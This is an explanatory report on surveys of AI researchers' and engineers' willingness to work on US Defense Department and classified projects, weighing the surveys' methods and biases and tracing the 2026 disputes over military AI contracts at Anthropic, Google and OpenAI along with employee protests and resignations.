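# Surveys of AI researchers' willingness to work on defense and classified projects

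## Why were AI researchers asked about defense work, and who answered?

Since 2019, several research groups have surveyed AI specialists to find out how many would build AI systems for a military, and on what terms. Four of these surveys took place between September 2019 and April 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, ran two of them, and academics at Cornell, Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania ran one. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, ran the other under contract to the US Department of Defense (DOD), also called the Department of War since 2025.

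### How the question arose

DOD used to be both the main funder and the main buyer of the military-relevant technology that private firms developed. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) explain in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* that it is neither for AI, because the tech industry leads the field and has more money to spend on it. Voss and Ryseff (2022) note in *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* that most AI talent works for large software companies that earn most of their revenue outside defense. DOD therefore has to persuade companies that do not need its business to work with it, and those companies have to keep their engineers. To court the industry, DOD opened the Defense Innovation Unit, with offices in Silicon Valley, in 2015, and a year later set up an advisory board under Eric Schmidt,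 Google's former chief executive.

Project Maven made engineers' willingness to do defense work a public issue. DOD launched Maven in 2017 as a pilot program in computer vision, software that detects and classifies objects in images, and Google took an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war." *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of signatures above 3,000. Several employees resigned. Google then let the contract lapse and said it would not support the use of AI in weapons.

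Protest did not always work. In 2018, Microsoft employees asked the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large DOD cloud-computing contract. Microsoft went ahead with the bid and won the contract in October 2019.

These episodes didn't show what AI staff in general thought, because a petition leaves out everyone who doesn't mind and everyone who minds but keeps quiet. In Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), Schimpf of the defense firm Anduril described a belief in Silicon Valley that the military shouldn't have these technologies at all. Two years earlier, Captain Sean Heritage of the Defense Innovation Unit had called the supposed rift "really a non-story." The existing data were also mixed. Aiken and colleagues cite a small 2016 study in which nearly 80 percent of participating tech and security professionals rated collaboration between the two communities as poor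 or very poor. They also cite a 2019 BuzzFeed News survey in which 59 percent of tech workers agreed that tech companies should work with the government on military projects, though BuzzFeed published little about how it found those workers.

DOD was worried enough about AI researchers' willingness to do defense work that it paid for a RAND survey on the subject. In *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, its request to the Office of Management and Budget for permission to run the survey, DOD said Google's engineers were responsible for the company's withdrawal from Maven and from the bidding for JEDI. It also complained that published commentary relied on writers' preconceptions or on anecdotes about individual engineers.

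### Grants, contracts, government jobs and classified work

"Defense work" covers several arrangements that a researcher could feel differently about. A DOD grant pays for research, often at a university, and the researcher usually keeps the same employer and much of the same routine. A DOD contract pays a private firm for something DOD wants, and an engineer at the firm may end up working on it without having applied to work for the military. A government job makes the researcher a public employee, either at DOD or at a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

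Classified work involves information that can legally be shared only with people the government has authorized. Contractors and government staff both do it, and both need a security clearance, the authorization granted after a background check. Plenty of defense work is unclassified, and many government jobs have nothing to do with defense.

CSET did try to keep some of these apart. In a pilot version of its DOD survey, it asked 42 people separately about accepting DOD grants for basic research, accepting them for applied research, working on DOD contracts at a company, and working for a company that has such contracts whatever their own part in them. To save space it then merged these into a single question about a project under "a DOD grant or contract." The headline result therefore mixes something like a professor's grant with something like an engineer's assignment. (For the 42 pilot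 respondents, CSET counted the answer about company contracts.)

CSET's other survey, of people with AI doctorates, included government as one of several employment sectors and did not single out defense. None of the four surveys asked respondents whether they would join a classified AI project, so any conclusion about that drawn from the results is an inference.

### The four surveys

The four surveys differ as much in their populations as in their questions. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Most had papers at the 2018 conferences, and another group had published there in 2015 and taken part in an earlier survey. Just over half of those who answered worked in North America, a third in Europe and 12 percent in Asia, so this is the only one of the four surveys with a truly international sample.

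*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) started with a list of nearly 3,500 people who had written AI-related dissertations at 20 top-ranked US universities, mostly between 2014 and 2018. CSET found email addresses for 2,325 of them. Of the 254 who completed the survey, 58 percent were US citizens.

For its DOD survey, CSET sampled people in industry. It drew about 4,000 names at random from LinkedIn users who listed skills such as machine learning or computer vision and worked for AI companies in one of six US metropolitan areas, including San Francisco and Washington. CSET calls them "AI professionals," a broad term that covers many engineers and data analysts and doesn't require having published anything.

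RAND published its survey results in 2022 as *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. The survey covered software engineers at large Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defense contractors, and graduates of top-ranked computer science departments. It ran from December 2020 to April 2021, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov.

| Survey | Dates | Population | Answers | Response rate | Funder | What it asked |
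|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019 | Authors of papers at NeurIPS or ICML, worldwide | 524 | 17% | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, Open Philanthropy, DOD's Minerva Research Initiative | Support for or opposition to researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools and military logistics |
| Aiken and colleagues, AI PhDs | Nov 2019–Jan 2020 | Recent AI PhDs from 20 top US universities | 254 | 11% | CSET; no outside funder named | "How likely are you to consider a job in the following sectors?" (government is one) |
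| Aiken and colleagues, DOD work | Mar–May 2020 | AI-skilled staff of AI companies in six US tech hubs | 160 | 4% | CSET; no outside funder named | Feelings, from negative to positive, about "working on an AI project funded by a DOD grant or contract" |
| RAND | Dec 2020–Apr 2021 | US software engineers in big tech and defense firms; computer science graduates | 1,178 | About 1% | DOD | Comfort with various military uses of AI |

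A lethal autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack.

The last column matters most when comparing results. Only the two CSET surveys asked people about their own working lives. Zhang and colleagues mainly asked whether *other* researchers should do certain work, and asked only those who objected about personal action. RAND asked about comfort with what the military might do with AI, but someone can be comfortable with a military logistics system without wanting to build one. CSET made much the same point when it later compared its DOD survey with RAND's. It also described its own question as a measure of behavior, which is an overstatement because respondents only said whether they would take a project.

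The same CSET comparison dates the DOD survey to 2019 and lists 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4 percent, which would imply nearly 12,000 invitations. The original report instead gives 160 responses to about 4,000 invitations in the spring of 2020, a rate of 4 percent. Its figures are the better ones to use because Aiken and colleagues explain how they counted. The 4 percent includes people who answered only some of the questions, and without them the rate falls to 3 percent.

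DOD money went into two of the four surveys. DOD paid for part of the study by Zhang and colleagues through the Minerva Research Initiative, its program for social science. It paid for all of RAND's study, through its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and its Office of Net Assessment, at an estimated cost of $650,000. There is no sign that DOD distorted the results of either study, and Zhang and colleagues reported low trust in militaries. The funding could still have affected who replied to RAND's survey, because RAND told people where the money came from.

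### How far off could the percentages be?

Figures like these are subject to sampling error and non-response bias. Sampling error arises because another random sample would have given a slightly different result, and it shrinks as more people answer. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer hold different views from the people who don't. More answers don't reduce this bias, and its size can't be calculated from the answers alone.

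In CSET's DOD survey, about 34 of the 140 people who answered the main question, or 24 percent, felt negative about DOD-funded work. For a random sample of that size, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 140), or about 7 points either way. If non-response did not bias the result, the true share would probably lie between 17 and 31 percent.

If people with negative views were half as likely to answer as everyone else, say at rates of 2 percent and 4 percent, the 34 negative answers would represent 1,700 people and the other 106 would represent 2,650. The true negative share would then be 1,700 out of 4,350, or 39 percent. If people with negative views were instead twice as likely to answer, perhaps because they wanted to object, their response rate would be 8 percent, the 34 answers would represent only 425 people, and the true share would be about 14 percent. In general,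 the true share is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the negative share in the survey and *r* is the negative group's response rate divided by everyone else's.

By the same formula, a majority of AI professionals could have held negative views only if those who did were less than a third as likely to answer as the others. That is a large gap, but it is conceivable given that 96 percent of the people invited did not respond.

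Aiken and colleagues compared respondents with the people they had set out to reach and found a reasonable match on city and company size. In pilot rounds, they also tested different invitations, including one that dropped the words "defense" and "security" from the description of the topic. Its response rate was slightly higher than that of the original wording and slightly lower than that of an invitation to a shorter survey. All three rates were between 3 and 4 percent. CSET took this as a hint that AI professionals don't answer surveys much, whatever the subject.

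The evidence is weak because each of these pilot rounds went to 300 people and drew only nine to twelve answers (3 to 4 percent). Two or three people could have produced the difference or hidden a real one. The test also didn't measure whether the mention of defense changed who replied. If it put off some critics and drew in as many enthusiasts, the response rate would stay the same.

CSET asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. The few who gave one said they thought they had received the survey by mistake, had no opinion, had no time, or did not feel comfortable. Roughly 280 people, or 7 percent of everyone contacted, opted out, well above the 160 who answered, and nobody knows what most of those who opted out thought of DOD. The pandemic may help explain the low response rate, since the fieldwork coincided with the first months of COVID-19. The surveys of AI talent with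 response rates of 10 to 20 percent also all included academics, who reply more readily than company staff.

That readiness skewed the results of the PhD survey toward people working in academia. Aiken and colleagues found that 54 percent of respondents worked there, while CSET's separate study of career histories had put the figure for such graduates at 34 percent.

Zhang and colleagues could check more thoroughly whether respondents differed from non-respondents, because information about published researchers' careers is public. They looked up 446 randomly chosen people who had not answered. Respondents were more likely to be academics (80 percent versus 68 percent) and PhD students (33 percent versus 20 percent). Their average h-index was also lower, at 14 versus 20. A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying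 bias in these differences. But the sample underrepresents senior researchers, who presumably have the most say over which projects a lab takes on, and people with similar careers can still differ in their opinions about the military.

RAND's survey had the most answers and the lowest response rate. The textbook margin of error for 1,178 answers, about 3 points, means little here because it assumes a random sample, which RAND never planned to draw. According to the *Supporting Statement* on its methods, RAND planned to recruit through targeted advertisements on sites such as LinkedIn and emails to purchased contacts, and expected about 10 percent to respond. (The same document gives a margin of error of 5 points for a group of 100, but that is the standard error; the 95 percent margin is nearly 10.) To limit non-response bias, RAND relied mainly on stressing how interesting the topic was,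 which seems as likely to attract people with strong opinions as to balance the sample. It offered no payment, reasoning that it could not afford enough to tempt highly paid engineers.

In a draft invitation submitted for approval under the name of project leader James Ryseff, RAND disclosed that DOD was funding the study and would have access to the responses, but promised to keep names confidential. An engineer who distrusted the military might have deleted the email, or might have responded because it was a rare chance to tell DOD so directly. RAND planned to look for bias by comparing respondents with the wider population, and to give more weight to underrepresented groups. Such weighting can correct for having too few respondents from one kind of company, but not for engineers who didn't respond because of their opinion of DOD.

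## Would AI professionals work on Defense Department projects?

Few of the AI professionals who answered CSET's 2020 survey rejected DOD work outright, but fewer than half felt positive about it. Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on a DOD-funded AI project, 39 percent felt neutral and 24 percent felt negative. (The total is 101 because of rounding.) CSET reported in an article on the results that 7 percent felt "extremely negative", which is about six people, since only 90 respondents saw a version of the question that offered that answer.

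Aiken and colleagues summarize this as most AI professionals being positive or neutral, but most are also negative or neutral. How many would work on a particular project depends heavily on the neutral 39 percent, and a question about general feelings can't show what they would do. Views didn't differ significantly between the East and West Coasts, or between very large companies and smaller ones, but with so few answers the survey could have detected only a big difference.

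### Reasons for and against

CSET asked people for their reasons to take DOD work, first in their own words and then from a list. In the open-ended answers, about 65 percent said the most convincing reason was the chance to do good, most often for the country ("helping protect my country and its citizens"). Forty percent mentioned research and funding, including access to military drones and unusual datasets, and money for work with no immediate commercial use. From the list, respondents chose interesting problems most often, followed by access to unique resources. Just under half chose civic duty, and a similar share chose the chance to influence DOD.

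Aiken told Axios that the biggest draw was "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems." That fits the responses to the list, but doing good came out well ahead in the open question. The difference may be partly due to wording. The open question asked which reason people found "most convincing," which they could answer with the best argument they knew of, while the list asked what they found "personally compelling." The list also had no option for advancing science, which some people had written in. Another possibility, which Aiken and colleagues suggest, is that people think of doing good first, then find interesting problems more compelling once they see them on a list.

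Harm was the main reason given against working on DOD projects, and 59 percent raised it in their own words. One respondent had the impression that "a lot of DOD work at this point is basically pointless murder." Others worried about autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, or DOD officials who don't understand the limits of AI. Constraints on research, including limits on publishing, came second. Seven people said there was no convincing reason to refuse. When respondents chose from a list of reasons, the most common choice was discomfort with how DOD might use the work. Fewer people chose low prestige or negative reactions from peers, so colleagues' opinions don't seem to be a major deterrent, though some people may not admit to being influenced by them.

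Negative respondents mostly objected to DOD itself. None of the 17 who answered the question about benefits chose advancing DOD's mission, while half of the 34 positive respondents did. Positive respondents complained more about practical problems, such as under-resourced projects. DOD could fix some of these problems by running its contracts differently, but that would do little to change the minds of people who object to its purpose.

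### What would make people more willing

CSET also gave 133 people a list of factors that might make them more willing to work on a DOD project. The most popular was a global benefit such as humanitarian relief, which came first among both positive and negative respondents. A majority also chose funding for basic research only. Just over 40 percent chose defensive rather than offensive uses, and similar shares chose stronger DOD commitments on safety and on privacy.

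Foreign threats divided people much more. Forty percent of positive respondents said an increased threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing, compared with 9 percent (3 out of 33) of negative ones. More negative respondents chose administrative or non-combat work, at 45 percent compared with 25 percent of positive ones. On these numbers, an appeal to foreign threats would mostly persuade people who already like the idea of DOD work.

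DOD adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, shortly before the survey. Two-thirds of respondents were not at all familiar with them. CSET provided a link to the principles and asked whether they changed respondents' willingness to work on DOD projects. Over half said no, and nearly all the others said they were more willing.

People who had worked for an employer with DOD-funded projects were more positive than those who hadn't, especially if they had worked on such a project themselves. Contact with DOD may improve people's opinion of it, or people who dislike the military may avoid such work. Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing the study by Aiken and colleagues, raised a third possibility, that repeated exposure makes ethically questionable work feel normal. Aiken told FedScoop that the link was significant but not causal.

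Aiken and colleagues also looked up respondents' current employers in federal contracting records. About 63 percent worked for a company that had held a DOD contract since 2015, and their views were no different from those of other respondents. If objectors were avoiding defense contractors as employers, the two groups' views should have differed. But objectors may not have known which companies were contractors. Just 17 percent of respondents said they always know who funds the projects they work on.

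### The experiment with five contracts

The survey included an experiment in which CSET randomly assigned each respondent to read one of five short descriptions of a DOD contract that their company was considering bidding for. Two contracts used machine learning to predict extreme weather, one for disaster relief in the United States and the other for global disaster relief with US allies. Another two used it in augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on what the wearer sees, to make soldiers more effective in battle. One of these was for US combat efforts and the other was part of an initiative with allies. The fifth applied machine learning to DOD's back-office operations. Respondents then said how willing they would be to work on the project and what they would do if their employer bid for it.

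Respondents were randomly assigned a description, so any differences between the groups beforehand should be due to chance. A large gap between their answers is therefore good evidence that the description caused it. But randomization doesn't make the respondents typical of the people who ignored the survey.

| Contract | People | Very or somewhat willing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather prediction, US disaster relief | 21 | 18 (86%) | 65–95% |
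| Weather prediction, global disaster relief | 26 | 21 (81%) | 62–91% |
| Headsets, US battlefield | 19 | 8 (42%) | 23–64% |
| Headsets, global battlefield, and back office (combined) | 52 | 28 or 29 (about 55%) | about 41–68% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction. Overall, 64 percent of the 118 participants were willing, which is 75 or 76 people, and 47 of them were in the first three groups. The other 28 or 29 were among the 27 people who read about the global battlefield contract and the 25 who read about the back office, but the total isn't enough to calculate how many were in each group.

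The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small groups. The simpler formula, the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would put the upper limit for 18 out of 21 at 101 percent. With only 19 people in the US battlefield group, the true share of willing AI professionals could be anywhere from under a quarter to nearly two-thirds, so the experiment can't show whether most would turn the headset project down. It does show that they prefer disaster relief, by 44 points between the two US projects, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 14 to 65 points. Aiken and colleagues found a significant difference when they pooled the US and global versions, and no significant difference between US and global projects.

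The 64 percent overall figure depends heavily on which contracts CSET chose to describe. Two of the five were about predicting the weather, and 47 of the 118 people read one of those. Of the other 71, 36 or 37 were willing, or about half.

The experiment also doesn't show exactly why people preferred disaster relief, because the descriptions changed the technology along with the purpose. Some respondents may prefer working on weather prediction to working on headsets. Such preferences could also help explain why average willingness was significantly lower for back-office software than for disaster relief, even though back-office software has little to do with combat.

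The battlefield project, an augmented-reality headset, was also fairly mild. A headset may help a soldier fight, but it isn't a weapon and doesn't choose targets. The 42 percent is therefore weak evidence of how many people would work on targeting software or a lethal autonomous weapon. Fewer probably would, since many respondents named harm as their main concern, but CSET didn't test this.

When asked what they would do if their employer bid for the contract, 36 percent of respondents said they would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on it. The most common response was to express interest for the disaster-relief contracts and to avoid the project for the headset contracts. Some respondents also said they would raise concerns with a superior. Public protest, resignation and speaking out publicly were the least common choices.

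For the headset and back-office contracts, most of the actions respondents chose opposed the bid, but the list offered seven ways to oppose a bid and only two to support it. An employer could also easily tolerate most of this opposition, since it can staff a project with other people if the objectors only ask to stay off it.

### What RAND's respondents were comfortable with

RAND described ways the US military might use AI and asked Silicon Valley engineers, defense-contractor engineers and computer science alumni how comfortable they were with each use. The scenarios varied in how far they were from the battlefield, how destructive the action was, and how closely humans oversaw the AI.

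Respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses, according to CSET's comparison of the two surveys. These included auditing financial transactions, helping in natural disasters and planning battlefield supplies. They also included shooting down unmanned weapons, so respondents accepted force when it was defensive and the target was a machine.

Respondents were less comfortable when AI was involved in killing people. About a third of those at the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to RAND's summary, which *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU* reprints. Human oversight mattered a great deal. CSET reports that 71 percent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. They were less concerned, though still significantly, about AI that recommends lethal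 force but leaves the decision to a human.

The three groups had more in common than talk of a rift suggests. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* (Edwards, 2022) reports that more than 75 percent of each group saw China and Russia as serious threats. Nearly 90 percent of all respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. The groups differed much more in military experience, with almost 20 percent of the defense-contractor engineers having served, compared with less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents.

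### Comfort is not willingness

RAND describes its report as covering engineers' "willingness to contribute" to DOD projects, but the findings in its summary are about comfort. An engineer could be comfortable with a system but unwilling to build it, since building it takes time from other work and means accepting the pay, the paperwork and some personal responsibility for the result. RAND's respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with uses like auditing, while CSET's were noticeably less keen on back-office work than on disaster relief. This suggests a gap between comfort and willingness, but only tentatively, because different people answered the two surveys.

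Beliefs about national security don't reliably predict willingness either. Large majorities in RAND's survey saw China and Russia as serious threats, but hardly any of CSET's negative respondents said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to work for DOD. Conversely, an engineer who is uncomfortable with a project may still take it for the salary or in the hope of influencing how DOD uses the result.

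Neither sample represents leading AI researchers. Among CSET's respondents, 60 percent named engineering as a main activity and 48 percent named data analysis. RAND surveyed software engineers, many of whom may never have worked on AI, so it goes too far when it concludes in its summary that most US "AI experts" don't oppose DOD's basic mission. CSET found some signs that people whose jobs did not involve AI research and development were more positive about DOD work. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but if it is real, researchers would be less willing than the headline figures suggest. A few researchers can matter a great deal to an advanced project, and a survey of 160 industry staff can't show what they would do.

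### Later surveys

Neither CSET nor RAND appears to have repeated its survey between 2023 and 2026. Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which could have changed how engineers feel about defense work. The closest later studies surveyed different groups and used different questions.

Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms. These decision-makers saw DOD as an attractive customer, and Bowne argues that contract law and DOD's purchasing rules are among the biggest obstacles to working with it. This helps explain which firms bid for DOD contracts, but an executive's interest in a contract doesn't show that the firm's engineers want to work on it.

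Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, come closer to testing whether people act on their objections. They asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States which companies they had applied to, and whether they worried about their labor being used for various purposes, including military ones. They also asked respondents to explain conflicting answers, such as strongly opposing military use but being interested in Amazon or Alphabet, which both have military contracts.

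Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Those who had applied to companies they objected to often said that they needed the money or that unethical employers were impossible to avoid. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Abdalla and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to be representative. Students looking for a first job also have less freedom to refuse than experienced AI staff. Still, the results suggest that some people who object to military work in surveys would apply to a company that does it.

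## Which military work do machine-learning researchers oppose, and do they act on it?

Machine-learning researchers object far more to weapons than to other military uses of AI. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues used a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) to score attitudes to other researchers' work on three applications.

| Application | Average score | Strongly opposed | Average of everyone else (calculated) |
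|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | about −0.3 |
| Intelligence surveillance | −0.3 | 20% | about 0.1 |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% | about 0.7 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if both cover the same people. Each strong opponent counts as −2, so the 20 percent who strongly opposed surveillance work contribute −0.4 to its average. The overall average is only −0.3, so the other 80 percent must have averaged slightly above zero, and the strongly opposed minority pulled the score below it. For autonomous weapons, even the people who did not strongly object leaned against the work on average.

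Respondents were rating other people's work, so the 0.5 for logistics doesn't measure how many would volunteer for it themselves. The question was also about researchers in each respondent's own country, so people in different countries would have had different militaries in mind. The results therefore describe attitudes to military AI in general, not to DOD in particular. Still, the order of the scores matches CSET's experiment, in which AI professionals preferred disaster relief to battlefield headsets.

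### What objectors said they would do

Zhang and colleagues asked people who objected to an application how they would respond to it. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75 percent said they would avoid it. Resigning or threatening to resign was less popular, chosen by 31 percent of all respondents.

Strong opponents made up 58 percent of the sample, while 31 percent of the sample chose resignation. Even if everyone who chose resignation was strongly opposed, nearly half of the strong opponents did not choose it. The answer also combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is a much less drastic step. About 80 percent of respondents were academics, whose universities are unlikely to build autonomous weapons, so for most of them the question was hypothetical.

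### Trust in the military

US researchers trust the US military much less than the US public does to develop and use AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues gave the military an average of 0.73, while the public had given it 1.56 in an earlier survey. Aiken and colleagues reported a similar lack of trust among AI professionals.

Trust in DOD matters because the same AI model can often do both work that researchers accept and work that they oppose. A language model that plans deliveries could also help choose targets. An engineer who trusts DOD may accept its assurance that it will use the model responsibly, while one who doesn't will want limits that DOD can't ignore. In 2026, AI companies and DOD fought over such limits.

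### From Anthropic's refusal to Google's agreement

Anthropic's Claude models were already running in DOD's classified systems when the two disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to restrict the models' use for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while DOD insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes." After talks collapsed in February, DOD designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two are now in court. A senior DOD official estimated in September that about 90 percent of the move to other companies' models was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

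On February 11, Google told the government that it was leaving a DOD drone-swarm program. It officially cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports, based on records that Bloomberg had seen, that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted DOD's terms. At OpenAI, employees dissented over the deal and at least one senior employee resigned, while some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The protest seems to have had some effect, but staff and customers objected at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the staff contributed.

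On April 27, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, published a letter asking Pichai to reject a deal for classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day. The company described it as an amendment to its existing DOD contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The amendment lets DOD connect its own software to Google's Gemini models.

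The deal surprised many of the staff who had campaigned against it. A researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly promised Google would not give in (*Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*).

The agreement addresses the two uses that Anthropic had refused by stating that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind DOD. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use that the government wants. The agreement therefore relies on the kind of trust that US researchers said they lacked in 2019.

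Google kept its position, telling staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. On May 1, DOD named it as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously estimated that the letter had about a thousand signatures by May 4.

### Who resigned

The protest continued on a small scale after the deal. In early May, DeepMind staff in Britain began a campaign for what would be the first union at a leading AI lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the company's DOD contracts.

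Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had tried to stop Google's Pentagon AI deal from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposing a safeguards framework that nobody evaluated. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so the objections reached the top of Google's research staff. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) recorded Turner's resignation in mid-July.

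More departures followed in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that research engineer Sofia Liguori left over the company's current military contracts. The BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

These reports cover only a handful of people, whereas 31 percent of respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey said they would resign or threaten to. Part of the gap is probably because saying you would resign is easier than giving up a salary. But the comparison is rough, because the survey asked about autonomous weapons, while Google's agreement covers any lawful use, including many that researchers accept. News reports also miss people who left quietly or threatened privately to resign.

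### Why the letter didn't stop the deal

The 2018 letter against Project Maven drew more than 3,000 signatures, about three times as many as the 2026 letter had by early May. The thousand or so people who had signed the 2026 letter are less than 1 percent of Google's workforce, and signatures don't measure the opinions of those who did not sign. The difference between the two counts therefore doesn't show that Google's staff have become more comfortable with military work.

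The anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues were unaware of the deal because Google had never clearly announced it to them, and that some hadn't heard of the letter either. This could explain a low signature count in the spring, but not why management signed the deal despite having the names of more than 600 objectors, some of them senior. By October, after months of news coverage, ignorance of the deal is a less plausible reason for staying quiet.

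Weaker bargaining power explains more. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven (not the reporter), blames layoffs, cost-cutting, and employers' hopes that AI will replace engineers. She also says that after Maven, Google closed its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made organizing harder. Nolan is a critic who left years ago, but the DeepMind researcher, who still works there, agreed that shrinking teams had made it harder to push back.

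Google also had more to lose by giving in to employees in 2026 than in 2018. The Next Web puts the original Maven contract at a few million dollars, so Google lost little money by dropping it. Palantir took over the work, so the protest didn't end it. By April 2026, several of Google's rivals had accepted DOD's terms. When Anthropic refused, DOD ordered the military and all its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Faced with that threat, Google might have rejected its employees' demands even if they had been as powerful as in 2018.

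The technology had changed too. Maven needed engineers to build a particular system, and they could refuse to join the project. Under the 2026 deal, DOD gets access to a general-purpose model that Google's researchers are improving anyway. The most common response among objectors in 2019 was to avoid the work, but a Gemini researcher has no separate military project to avoid. The DeepMind researcher complained that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people. A researcher in that position can protest, leave or carry on, and outsiders can't tell whether those who carry on object. No survey has measured the effect of this change, but it would produce fewer visible refusals even if opinions had stayed the same.

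Researchers' opinions may also have changed since 2019. Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its website in February 2025, and people who joined Google after that knew, or could have known, that the pledge was gone. But there is little direct evidence of a shift, because nobody has asked a comparable group the 2019 questions again.

The closest evidence is a University College London survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the survey invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and the paper analyzes 4,260 responses. Asked how government funding for AI should change, respondents were much less enthusiastic about military AI than about healthcare and education. This gives no sign of a shift toward military work, but the published results do not cover respondents' willingness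 to do such work themselves.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what worried them most about AI and sorted the answers into about 50 categories, none of them specifically about military use. The largest category, malicious use, made up 11 percent of answers and included at least one that named "armed forces." Military AI doesn't seem to be most researchers' biggest worry, but the question didn't let them name a second.

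The evidence that researchers have less bargaining power and more to lose by refusing is stronger than the evidence that their views have changed. Google signed within hours of receiving the letter, which suggests that it had already decided and did not expect the objectors to make it reconsider.

### What students said and where they applied

Abdalla and colleagues asked computer science students about both their views and their job applications, which avoids comparing survey respondents with a different group of people who protested. Of the 80 final-year students and recent graduates who answered the question on military use, 38 (48 percent) had no concern about their labor being used for it, 18 had a slight concern, 14 a concern and 10 a strong concern.

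Each answer stated what the respondent would do. People with a slight concern said they would avoid teams that directly supplied military contracts, but would still apply to other teams at the same company. Those with a concern said they would also avoid teams that might contribute indirectly. Those with a strong concern said they would not apply to any company that supplied the military.

This makes the gap between what students said and what they did smaller than it first appears. The survey counted an application to Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft as a possible conflict even for students with only a slight concern about military use. But a student with a slight concern who applied to Amazon's shopping business did what their chosen answer allowed. Only the 10 students with a strong concern would clearly have contradicted themselves by applying to one of these companies, and Abdalla and colleagues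 do not report how many did.

Some applicants also didn't know about the companies' military work. Of the twelve people with a possible conflict who answered a question about it, three knew about all the examples in the survey, three knew about some, and six knew about none. Twelve answers are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that people who apply haven't always decided to set an objection aside.

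After learning about a company's conduct, 55 percent of students with a possible conflict said they were less likely to apply. That figure covers all five issues in the survey, including privacy and the environment, and there is no separate figure for military use. On military use, students often said their answer depended on what their own team would be doing. One would have felt differently if the companies "directly developed arms." Another would still apply to a company that sold cloud services to the military, but would consider those sales before accepting a job. Zhang and colleagues' respondents made a similar distinction when they accepted logistics and rejected weapons.

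Among male students, 58 percent had no concern about military use, compared with 30 percent of other students. These groups had only 50 and 30 people, and Abdalla and colleagues call such comparisons exploratory.

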